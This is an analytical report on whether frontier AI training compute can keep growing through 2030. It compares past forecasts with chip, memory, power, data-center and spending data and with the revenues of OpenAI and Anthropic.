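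CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* described this slowdown more precisely, noting that compute for the largest models had been growing more slowly since the start of the decade. It added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing, which is harder to judge. OpenAI did choose a smaller training run for GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Most of that money may well go to running models and to experiments, so it is weak evidence of the size of the largest model.

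### Trend forecasts and the choice of rate

According to Epoch AI, a forecaster could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy by extending the 2020 trend. Growth of 4x a year fits much of the period well, as the earlier comparison with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra showed. But the best-known growth rate in 2020 was 11.5x a year, and the 4x estimate came from an analysis published in 2022, so a forecaster in 2020 would also have needed to choose the right trend.

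A smooth curve with the right growth rate will still often miss the size of the largest training run on a given date. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x a year gives 1.8e26 FLOP for the end of 2024, about 3.5 times the actual record at the time. Two months later, Grok 3 used 1.6 times as much compute as the same trend implied.

The accuracy of Besiroglu and colleagues' forecast for 2025 depends on when in the year one checks it. On January 1, the record of 5.0e25 FLOP was well within their interval. By July, Grok 4 had used more than three times the compute at the interval's upper end, and it would still be above the interval if the estimate of its compute is three times too high. Grok 4 also came very close to the lower end of their interval for 2030.

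Their interval was too narrow partly because each simulated path was smooth. The growth rate and the date when growth slowed varied between simulations, but none allowed for a developer suddenly moving far ahead of the trend. Their assumption about when growth would slow remains largely untested, because the most heavily weighted scenario has the fast trend lasting until about 2030.

### Spending forecasts and the size of budgets

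Cotra multiplied a projected budget by projected FLOP per dollar to get 4e26 FLOP for 2025, close to the roughly 5e26 used for Grok 4. The two inputs were probably less accurate than their product. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP, and Grok 4's compute would cost around $700 million. On those assumptions, Cotra overestimated the budget and underestimated FLOP per dollar, and the errors mostly cancelled out. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would make both errors somewhat larger.

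In 2022 Cotra became a little less confident that anyone would train a $1 billion model by 2025. Other forecasters expected far less spending. In a forecasting tournament that year, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier tournaments) expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. AI 2027 cites an estimate of about $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the middle of 2022. By that estimate, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low in 2022.

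Cotra's forecast is more likely to be wrong about growth after 2025. She assumed spending would grow about 1.33x to 1.4x a year. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models had been growing 2.5x a year, and its November 2026 dashboard gives about 3.5x. If training compute keeps growing 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it will pass her 2030 figure in 2027. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on her report, describes an analysis by a critic named Crox, who found that she had underestimated annual growth in effective compute. He split that growth into factors including spending, the price of compute and the length of training runs.

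### Supply forecasts and the step from chips to runs

Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold and 12 to 16 million were operating. His projection was about 10% below the number sold and 13% to 50% above the number operating. Sales are the fairer comparison because he derived the projection from production.

This accuracy is also partly due to errors that cancelled out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies just under 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to grow only 2.1x that year. If growth stays above his assumption, his later totals will be too low. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow between 2x and 3x in 2026, which would take it from 20 million to between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year. Dean projected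 40 million.

More recent data also suggest that Dean's production forecast was somewhat low. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was growing 2.5x a year, while Dean had expected annual production to grow about 2.3x in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips alone, which is as much AI computing power as Dean estimated the whole world produced in 2023.

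His estimate of the leading developer's share has held up well so far. Nine percent of 18 million H100-equivalents is 1.6 million, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The forecast was less accurate about the training runs themselves. Dean projected a run of 1e27 FLOP between October 2024 and May 2025, a period that was mostly over when he published. The largest known model released by then was Grok 3, at an estimated 3.5e26 FLOP. The most likely cause of the error is his assumption that 40% of a developer's compute goes into training one model. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took less than a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024, and so an even smaller share of its total compute spending. Dean's 40% may cover more than final runs, since it could include large runs that never led to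 a release. Even so, if a developer divides its training compute among several models and many failed attempts, its largest run will be much smaller than his method predicts.

The assumption about market share makes longer forecasts less reliable. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with two leading developers that together use 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Dean's forecast stops at the end of 2027, with one company using about 20% of the world's AI chips. Extending his growth rates to the end of 2030 would raise that company's share to about two-thirds.

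## Can enough chips be made, powered and connected?

A training run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 looks physically possible, but compute could not keep growing 5x a year for long after that. Epoch AI reached the first conclusion in August 2024 by estimating the largest run that each physical limit would allow on its own.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
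| Power across several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Communication delays between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

These estimates are based on what chipmakers and utilities were already planning, so they do not account for an emergency effort to build more. Epoch AI also estimated the supply of training data, with an even wider range. Part of the analysis can now be checked against two years of evidence on chips and power.

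### Wafers, packaging and memory

The arithmetic in an AI chip happens on a logic die, a small rectangle cut from a silicon wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die store data and supply it fast enough to keep the die busy. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic dies and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

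In 2024, Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit production more than wafers would. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia might ship that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of logic chips. TSMC had recently been expanding its packaging capacity by 30% to 100% a year, and forecasts for memory were in the same range, so Epoch AI assumed that the number of AI dies would grow at that rate. It also assumed that new chips would get about 44% faster each year. Together, these assumptions imply that the total computing power of newly made chips would grow by 1.9x to 2.9x a year.

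Adding up production through 2030 gives the world's stock of chips. To get from there to a single run, Epoch AI assumed that:

- One developer has 10% to 40% of the stock.
- It can use about 80% of its share for training. A developer that spends as much compute serving each model as training it, while its training compute grows 4x a year, would have roughly four-fifths of its chips free for the next model.
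- The run lasts between two and nine months.

The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

The 80% is the most doubtful of these assumptions, since OpenAI's final training runs may have used only about 5% of its compute in 2025. The 100 million figure is therefore what a developer could use for one run if it stopped almost all other uses of its compute.

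A run of 2e29 FLOP would need a little under 20 million H100-equivalents, far fewer than the 100 million used for one run in the median projection. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's output, the world would have to make about 100 million H100-equivalents in total for a 2e29 FLOP run to be possible.

### Chip sales since 2024

TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity faster than Epoch AI's sources expected. The sources projected 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, followed by growth of 60% a year. Epoch AI now estimates that capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025, to 65,000 to 75,000.

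The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about as fast as the 2024 analysis assumed. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, in the upper half of the 1.9x to 2.9x range.

The 2.5x measures growth in new sales, while the 3.3x a year that Epoch AI reported in January 2026 measures growth since 2022 in the total capacity of all chips sold. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show a slowdown. The 3.3x includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100, and the 2.5x leaves that surge out. The total also keeps growing faster than sales for a while after a surge. If manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in that year, and sales then grew 2.5x a year, the total would grow 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027.

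There are some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Quarterly growth can be very uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

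The next table extends chip sales from the end of 2025 at three growth rates, assuming that no chips wear out. It also gives the share of the world's stock that one nine-month training run would occupy at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 21 million H100-equivalents. A run of 1.6e30 FLOP, the size reached by July 2030 if training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, would need about 170 million.

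| Annual growth in chip sales | World stock, end of 2029 | Share for 2e29 FLOP | Share for 1.6e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 870 million | 2% | 20% |
| 2x | 420 million | 5% | 40% |
| 1.5x | 180 million | 12% | 93% |

A frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed computing capacity while it ran. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, a developer could reach 2e29 FLOP with the same share of the world's chips, but staying on the 5x trend would take 20% of them. If sales grow only 2x a year, staying on that trend would take 40%, which is more than the 32% that Epoch AI's assumptions allow (80% of a 40% share). Training entirely at 8-bit precision could halve all these shares, but only once.

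### The memory shortage

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck. Across 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

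Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the memory of its earlier H200. Memory makers also sold a great deal to China until new US export controls stopped them. The four American chip designers then bought nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

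Much of the 2.5x annual growth happened while memory was already scarce, so the memory shortage has not prevented growth at that pace. But it makes a return to the pace of 2023 unlikely in the next year or so. The HBM market nearly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron, though some of that rise may have come from higher prices.

The supply of logic chips may be the next bottleneck. Chips such as Rubin use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and AI will take a growing share of its capacity. But the same factories also make chips for phones and computers, so AI companies can get more capacity by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. They can't do this with HBM, because almost all of it already goes to AI. If TSMC gave all its most advanced capacity to AI chips until 2030, and packaging and memory kept up, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate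 for the largest training run would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

### How much power a run needs

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 4e25 FLOP. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power such a run would need in 2030:

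- Chips would do about 4x as much computation per watt, if efficiency kept improving 1.28x a year.
- Training at 8-bit precision would double that again.
- Runs would last 3x as long, or a little over 200 days instead of 72.

Together these make a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, and 200 times the power of Meta's cluster is roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). Longer runs reduce the power needed at any moment but not the total energy. If 8-bit training saved no power, the run would need about 11 GW.

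For comparison, all US data centers together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024. Aluminium smelters, which are among the factories that use the most power, need up to about 1 GW each.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, turns the same reasoning into a growth rate:

power growth = compute growth / (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency).

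Compute grew 4x a year, run length 1.26x and energy efficiency 1.4x. Dividing the first rate by the other two implies that power grew about 2.3x a year, close to the measured 2.2x. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW, and the cluster xAI used for Grok 3 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

EPRI assumed that through 2030 compute would grow about 4.2x a year, efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x, and run length only 1.1x to 1.2x. Under these assumptions, power would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, and the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The 6 GW estimate from 2024 is near the lower end of that range.

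The upper half of this range depends on EPRI's questionable assumption that compute will keep growing at a nearly fixed rate even if training runs stop getting longer, which would require more chips and more power. Developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, as EPRI acknowledged. Epoch AI adds that the forecast does not examine in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity.

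### Sites and grids

The largest AI data centers now draw close to 1 GW. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3x a year). Computation per watt at the leading sites has therefore improved about 1.4x a year, faster than the 1.28x Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

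Before GPT-5 came out, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, argued that power would soon interrupt scaling. Training on ten times as many chips as GPT-5 would require a data center of 1 to 2.5 GW, or several sites working together, and no such data center existed. Building one does take years, as the post said, but developers started early enough that sites at the lower end of that range are now nearly complete.

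Larger sites are under construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a Google site called Goodnight to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million would be a doubling every 11 months instead of every seven. Growth at single sites is therefore about to slow, unless the list is missing a larger site. It could be, since Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and is hard to hide.

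At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Hyperion could complete a run of about 3.5e28 FLOP in nine months. A run of 2e29 FLOP in the same time would take nearly six such sites, or about three if the developer trained entirely in 8-bit precision.

Connecting sites to the grid may be harder than generating the electricity. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that US transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete, that new power plants waited an average of about five years for a grid connection, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. Disputes add to the delay. When Amazon arranged to take 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW, arguing that the deal avoided the shared costs of the grid.

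Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power. When xAI doubled the number of chips at its first Memphis site, it ran gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, and they are cheap compared with the chips they power. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building and running new gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of H100s. It expected this to rise to about 40% by 2030, because computation per dollar was improving faster than computation per watt.

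Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from about 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI data centers would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. The leading company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for training, which gives 8 GW for one run. The full range was 2 to 45 GW because the inputs were very uncertain.

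AI's power capacity has probably grown faster than on Epoch AI's path, which would have put US capacity at about 8 GW by mid-2026. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the US had half of that, as EPRI assumed, its share was already above 10 GW.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 6 GW in one place can split a training run across several sites. Training processes tokens in batches and updates the parameters once per batch. Each site can process part of a batch separately, but before every update the sites have to combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter.

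Distance makes this slower, but not by enough to matter much. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting data centers across the US. Combining the gradients would take two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could process about 1.4e16 tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of 6e31 FLOP.

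The amount of data to exchange is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending 8-bit gradients through a single modern network switch would take about five seconds per update, which would cap the run at 3e28 FLOP. Developers can raise this cap by installing many switches side by side. Epoch AI thought the connections feasible by 2030 would allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP and cost little compared with the chips.

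Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronised training between sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Sites this close can each have their own grid connection but may still depend on the same regional power supply. Spreading a run across several grid regions would relieve a regional shortage, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this for a frontier model. EPRI suggests that companies still build very large single sites because they have not yet used up the good locations, and because long-distance training needs extensive new fibre and wastes some computing time.

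### How long a run can last

Longer runs need fewer chips and less power for the same compute, but they are largely committed to the chips and methods available when they start. A competitor that starts later and finishes on the same day has less time but can use better chips and methods.

A simple model shows where waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts T years, while better hardware and algorithms together multiply the value of each chip-hour by g every year. The run achieves an amount proportional to T × g^(−T), because an earlier start means older technology. This is greatest when

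T = 1 / ln(g).

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, so g is about 4.05 and the best length, T, is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved only 2x a year, the best length would be about 12 months, and at 6x a year it would be under six months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If frontier training runs keep getting longer by 1.4x a year, as they have recently, they would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). An earlier analysis put the date at 2029 because it assumed that runs could last a full year. Both dates are uncertain by a couple of years, and competition may keep runs shorter than either limit.

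Longer training runs can't add much more compute. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for perhaps 120. Going from 100 days to 8.6 months would multiply compute by 2.6, about as much as it grows in seven months at 5x a year.

### Communication delays inside a cluster

Adding chips to a training run eventually stops making it faster. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated where this happens in their 2024 paper *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. Epoch AI, Erdil's employer, summarised the paper in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

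Training consists of a long series of steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of B tokens and then updates its parameters. A compute-optimal model with N parameters processes about 20N tokens, so it needs 20N/B steps, one after another. Within a step, the chips have to exchange results at least four times for every layer of the model. Each exchange takes a minimum time t_latency, however many chips there are. The run can therefore finish in a time t_train only if

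(20N / B) × 4 × (number of layers) × t_latency ≤ t_train.

With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, which allows about 1.8 billion steps in three months. If each batch contains 4 million tokens, the largest possible model has around 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2e31 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. Adding chips doesn't raise the limit, but lengthening the run does. The number of parameters and the number of tokens both rise in proportion to the run's length, so a run three times as long could use nine times the compute.

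Efficiency starts to fall well before the wall. As more chips share the work, each gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations and requires moving about 3d² numbers to and from memory. When d is large, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement and keeps the chip busy, but when d is small, the chip is idle much of the time while data moves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with 2024 hardware and a three-month run, utilisation would begin to drop at about 2e28 FLOP. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training compute would reach it between late 2027 and early 2028 if it grew 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4.

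This estimate appears to conflict with Epoch AI's conclusion that 2e29 FLOP is feasible. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI allowed runs of up to nine months. The rest comes mostly from batch size. Larger batches reduce the number of steps and give each chip more work per step, so they ease both the latency wall and the loss of efficiency. But they help only up to the critical batch size. Until that point, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed, because the gradient becomes more accurate. Beyond it, the gradient is already accurate enough that most of the compute used on extra tokens is wasted.

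The critical batch size rises as a model improves, but nobody has published good evidence of how fast it rises at the frontier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. In another 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues found faster growth, with B = 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For a compute-optimal run of 2e28 FLOP on about 260 trillion tokens, this formula gives batches of around 106 million tokens, compared with about 4 million for GPT-3. With batches that large, utilisation would not drop until about 3e30 FLOP, far above what power or chips are likely to allow by 2030. However, using the formula at this scale means extrapolating far beyond any published experiment.

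If the formula is wrong, developers could still exceed 2e28 FLOP, but they would need more chips and power for each further increase. Faster connections would also help, though since 2017 delays have improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance.

### Which limit binds first

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training, followed by chip production. It thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants and the US had added 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* still called power "a key constraint". Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's central estimate, data movement would limit training before power or chip production did, but only if batches can't grow much faster than they assumed.

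The best-documented shortage in 2026 is of memory. Suppliers have none left to sell, while the power available at the largest sites has more than doubled each year. This does not establish that the order of the limits has changed, because Epoch AI has not published a new comparison of all of them. A power shortage may also be harder to see than a memory shortage. Buyers compete openly for memory, so a shortage quickly affects prices and waiting lists, but figures for open data centers may miss those that never got a grid connection.

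By 2030, power will probably be the tighter limit again. If chip sales grow 2.5x a year until the end of 2029, the world will have about 870 million H100-equivalents. Even if all of them were four times as efficient as an H100, they would need around 370 GW, including servers and cooling. If efficiency instead improved 1.4x a year, they would still need about 200 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI considered a little over 100 GW plausible for AI worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 GW in the US. Unless much more electricity than that is available for AI, growth in chip sales will have to slow to 2x a year or less.

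Neither outcome would rule out a run of 2e29 FLOP, which needs about 6 GW. But a run on the 5x trend in July 2030 would be eight times larger. With the same efficiency and duration, it would draw about 45 GW, nearly all the power that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for AI in the US.

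## Can developers pay for the growth, and how quickly can they build?

Developers can probably afford to keep training compute growing 4x a year until about 2028. If that trend continued, a single training run would cost more than $100 billion by 2030, and paying for it would take far more AI revenue than exists today. Some forecasters expect an earlier slowdown, because bigger projects take longer to build or because the leading developers will soon be using most of the world's AI chips.

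### What 4x growth costs

Spending has to rise as fast as compute, except for what developers save as computation gets cheaper:

spending growth = compute growth / price-performance growth.

If compute grows 4x a year, spending must roughly triple every year. It must grow 3.1x a year if price-performance grows 1.3x, and 2.7x if price-performance grows 1.5x.

At the $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, Grok 4's training compute would cost around $700 million. If price-performance then improves 1.4x a year, a run on the 4x trend would cost about $2 billion in July 2026, $16 billion in July 2028 and $130 billion in July 2030. On the 5x trend, the 2030 run would cost about $400 billion.

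The price of renting computation sometimes rises. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for scarce capacity.

Buying the hardware takes much more money up front than renting it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $230 billion. The run would use up only part of this value, since the chips last for years. Renting the hardware for the run would cost about $50 billion at the prices assumed above.

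### The cloud companies' budgets

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so cloud companies pay for much of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, not all of it on AI.

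Even 84% growth is well short of a yearly tripling. The leading developers can still triple their own compute spending for a while, but only by taking a larger share of what the cloud companies build.

The cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before investment, grew about 23%. If those trends continued, expenditure would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though changing the start date of the fit shifts that estimate by about a quarter.

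Results for that quarter broadly fit the projection. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. The German investor article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* reports that Meta's capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time. This happened about a year earlier than Epoch AI's trend for Meta predicted.

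All five companies remain profitable, because they deduct the cost of equipment from profits gradually, over its working life. But they now need outside money to keep raising their budgets. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports that Bank of America expects them to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover.

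Forecasts diverge after that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend to over $1 trillion in 2027. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* reaches $1.1 trillion that year but stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

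However, analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Their flat forecasts for the years after 2027 may partly reflect caution about a distant period.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Revenue at the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, has grown even faster than their compute spending. Companies growing this quickly usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. OpenAI accounted for just over $40 billion of the August total, three times its figure a year earlier. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales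 made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). This was well ahead of plan. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had prepared for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage in the first quarter grew at a rate equivalent to eightyfold a year, the French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026.

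Anthropic had bought its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so its revenue grew without a matching rise in costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue and spent nearly $10 billion on compute.

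In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, including at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. At $2 per H100-hour, $5.9 billion buys about 4e27 FLOP, which is roughly what a run on the 5x trend from Grok 4 would have needed in November 2026. So Anthropic could have paid for such a run, but only by giving up almost all other research for six months.

Revenue growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly grew sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, to $65 billion. From the end of July to the end of October, it grew at an annualized rate of about 2.4x. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and growth was much faster in October than in the previous two months.

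Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's named contracts for future compute at about $800 billion in total, and estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts fewer contracts, worth $630 billion, and finds that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of them.

Anthropic could cover those payments for a while even if its revenue were lower than expected. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock-market debut in November 2026, when it raised another $107 billion from public and private investors. But Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect the company to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030.

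### Longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly as projects got bigger. Investors are too unsure of the returns to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step. How long they wait depends on the lead time, from planning a project to releasing the model. Larger projects have longer lead times because they need things that take longer to build:

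| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

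Lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

We can roughly reproduce this delay. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 years at 2.2x a year. That is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so if each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, the extra lead time rises from zero to 1.8 years and averages 0.9. If each yearly round of growth takes 0.9 years longer, the 5.3 rounds take almost five years longer in total. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase, which by the same calculation gives a delay of less than two years.

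Construction has been quicker than the argument assumed. Epoch AI now finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In 2025, it cited Meta's Hyperion as a project with a lead time of four to five years, due in late 2029 or 2030. In June 2026, it moved its forecast for Hyperion up to January 2028.

Investors haven't paused between steps either. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so its spending sped up after Epoch AI published the argument.

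Chip factories, however, take more than two years to build. The memory shortage shows how one slow part of the supply chain can hold back the rest, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Lead times are therefore more likely to slow global chip production than to slow construction at any one site.

If lead times slow investment, the effect on the largest training runs would come later. Epoch AI noted that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training.

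### Running out of share to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they start from 20% and grow 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x, as in Epoch AI's example of two leading developers, their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t.

They would have every AI chip in the world after 5.6 years, in the middle of 2031.

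The date depends heavily on how fast the world's stock of compute grows. If it grew 2.5x a year instead of 3x, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 100% of it in 3.4 years, and at 2x a year they would reach it in 2.3 years. Their limit is also below 100%, because Google and Meta need chips for search, advertising and their own models. If OpenAI and Anthropic could get no more than half of the world's compute, they would reach that limit in 3.2 years at the original growth rates, which is early 2029.

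Other companies will give up chips if the price is high enough. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI. The leading developers can offer high prices as long as they earn more from each chip than other users do. They need many of those chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3x to 4x.

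Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For the total to keep growing 4x a year, chip output would have to grow at the same rate, and spending would have to triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, AI capital expenditure would reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and nearly $30 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

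The share argument is the most convincing case for a slowdown because it relies on arithmetic rather than guesses about investors. It is weaker as a forecast of the largest training run, because developers could keep enlarging that run for some time by using more of their chips for it.

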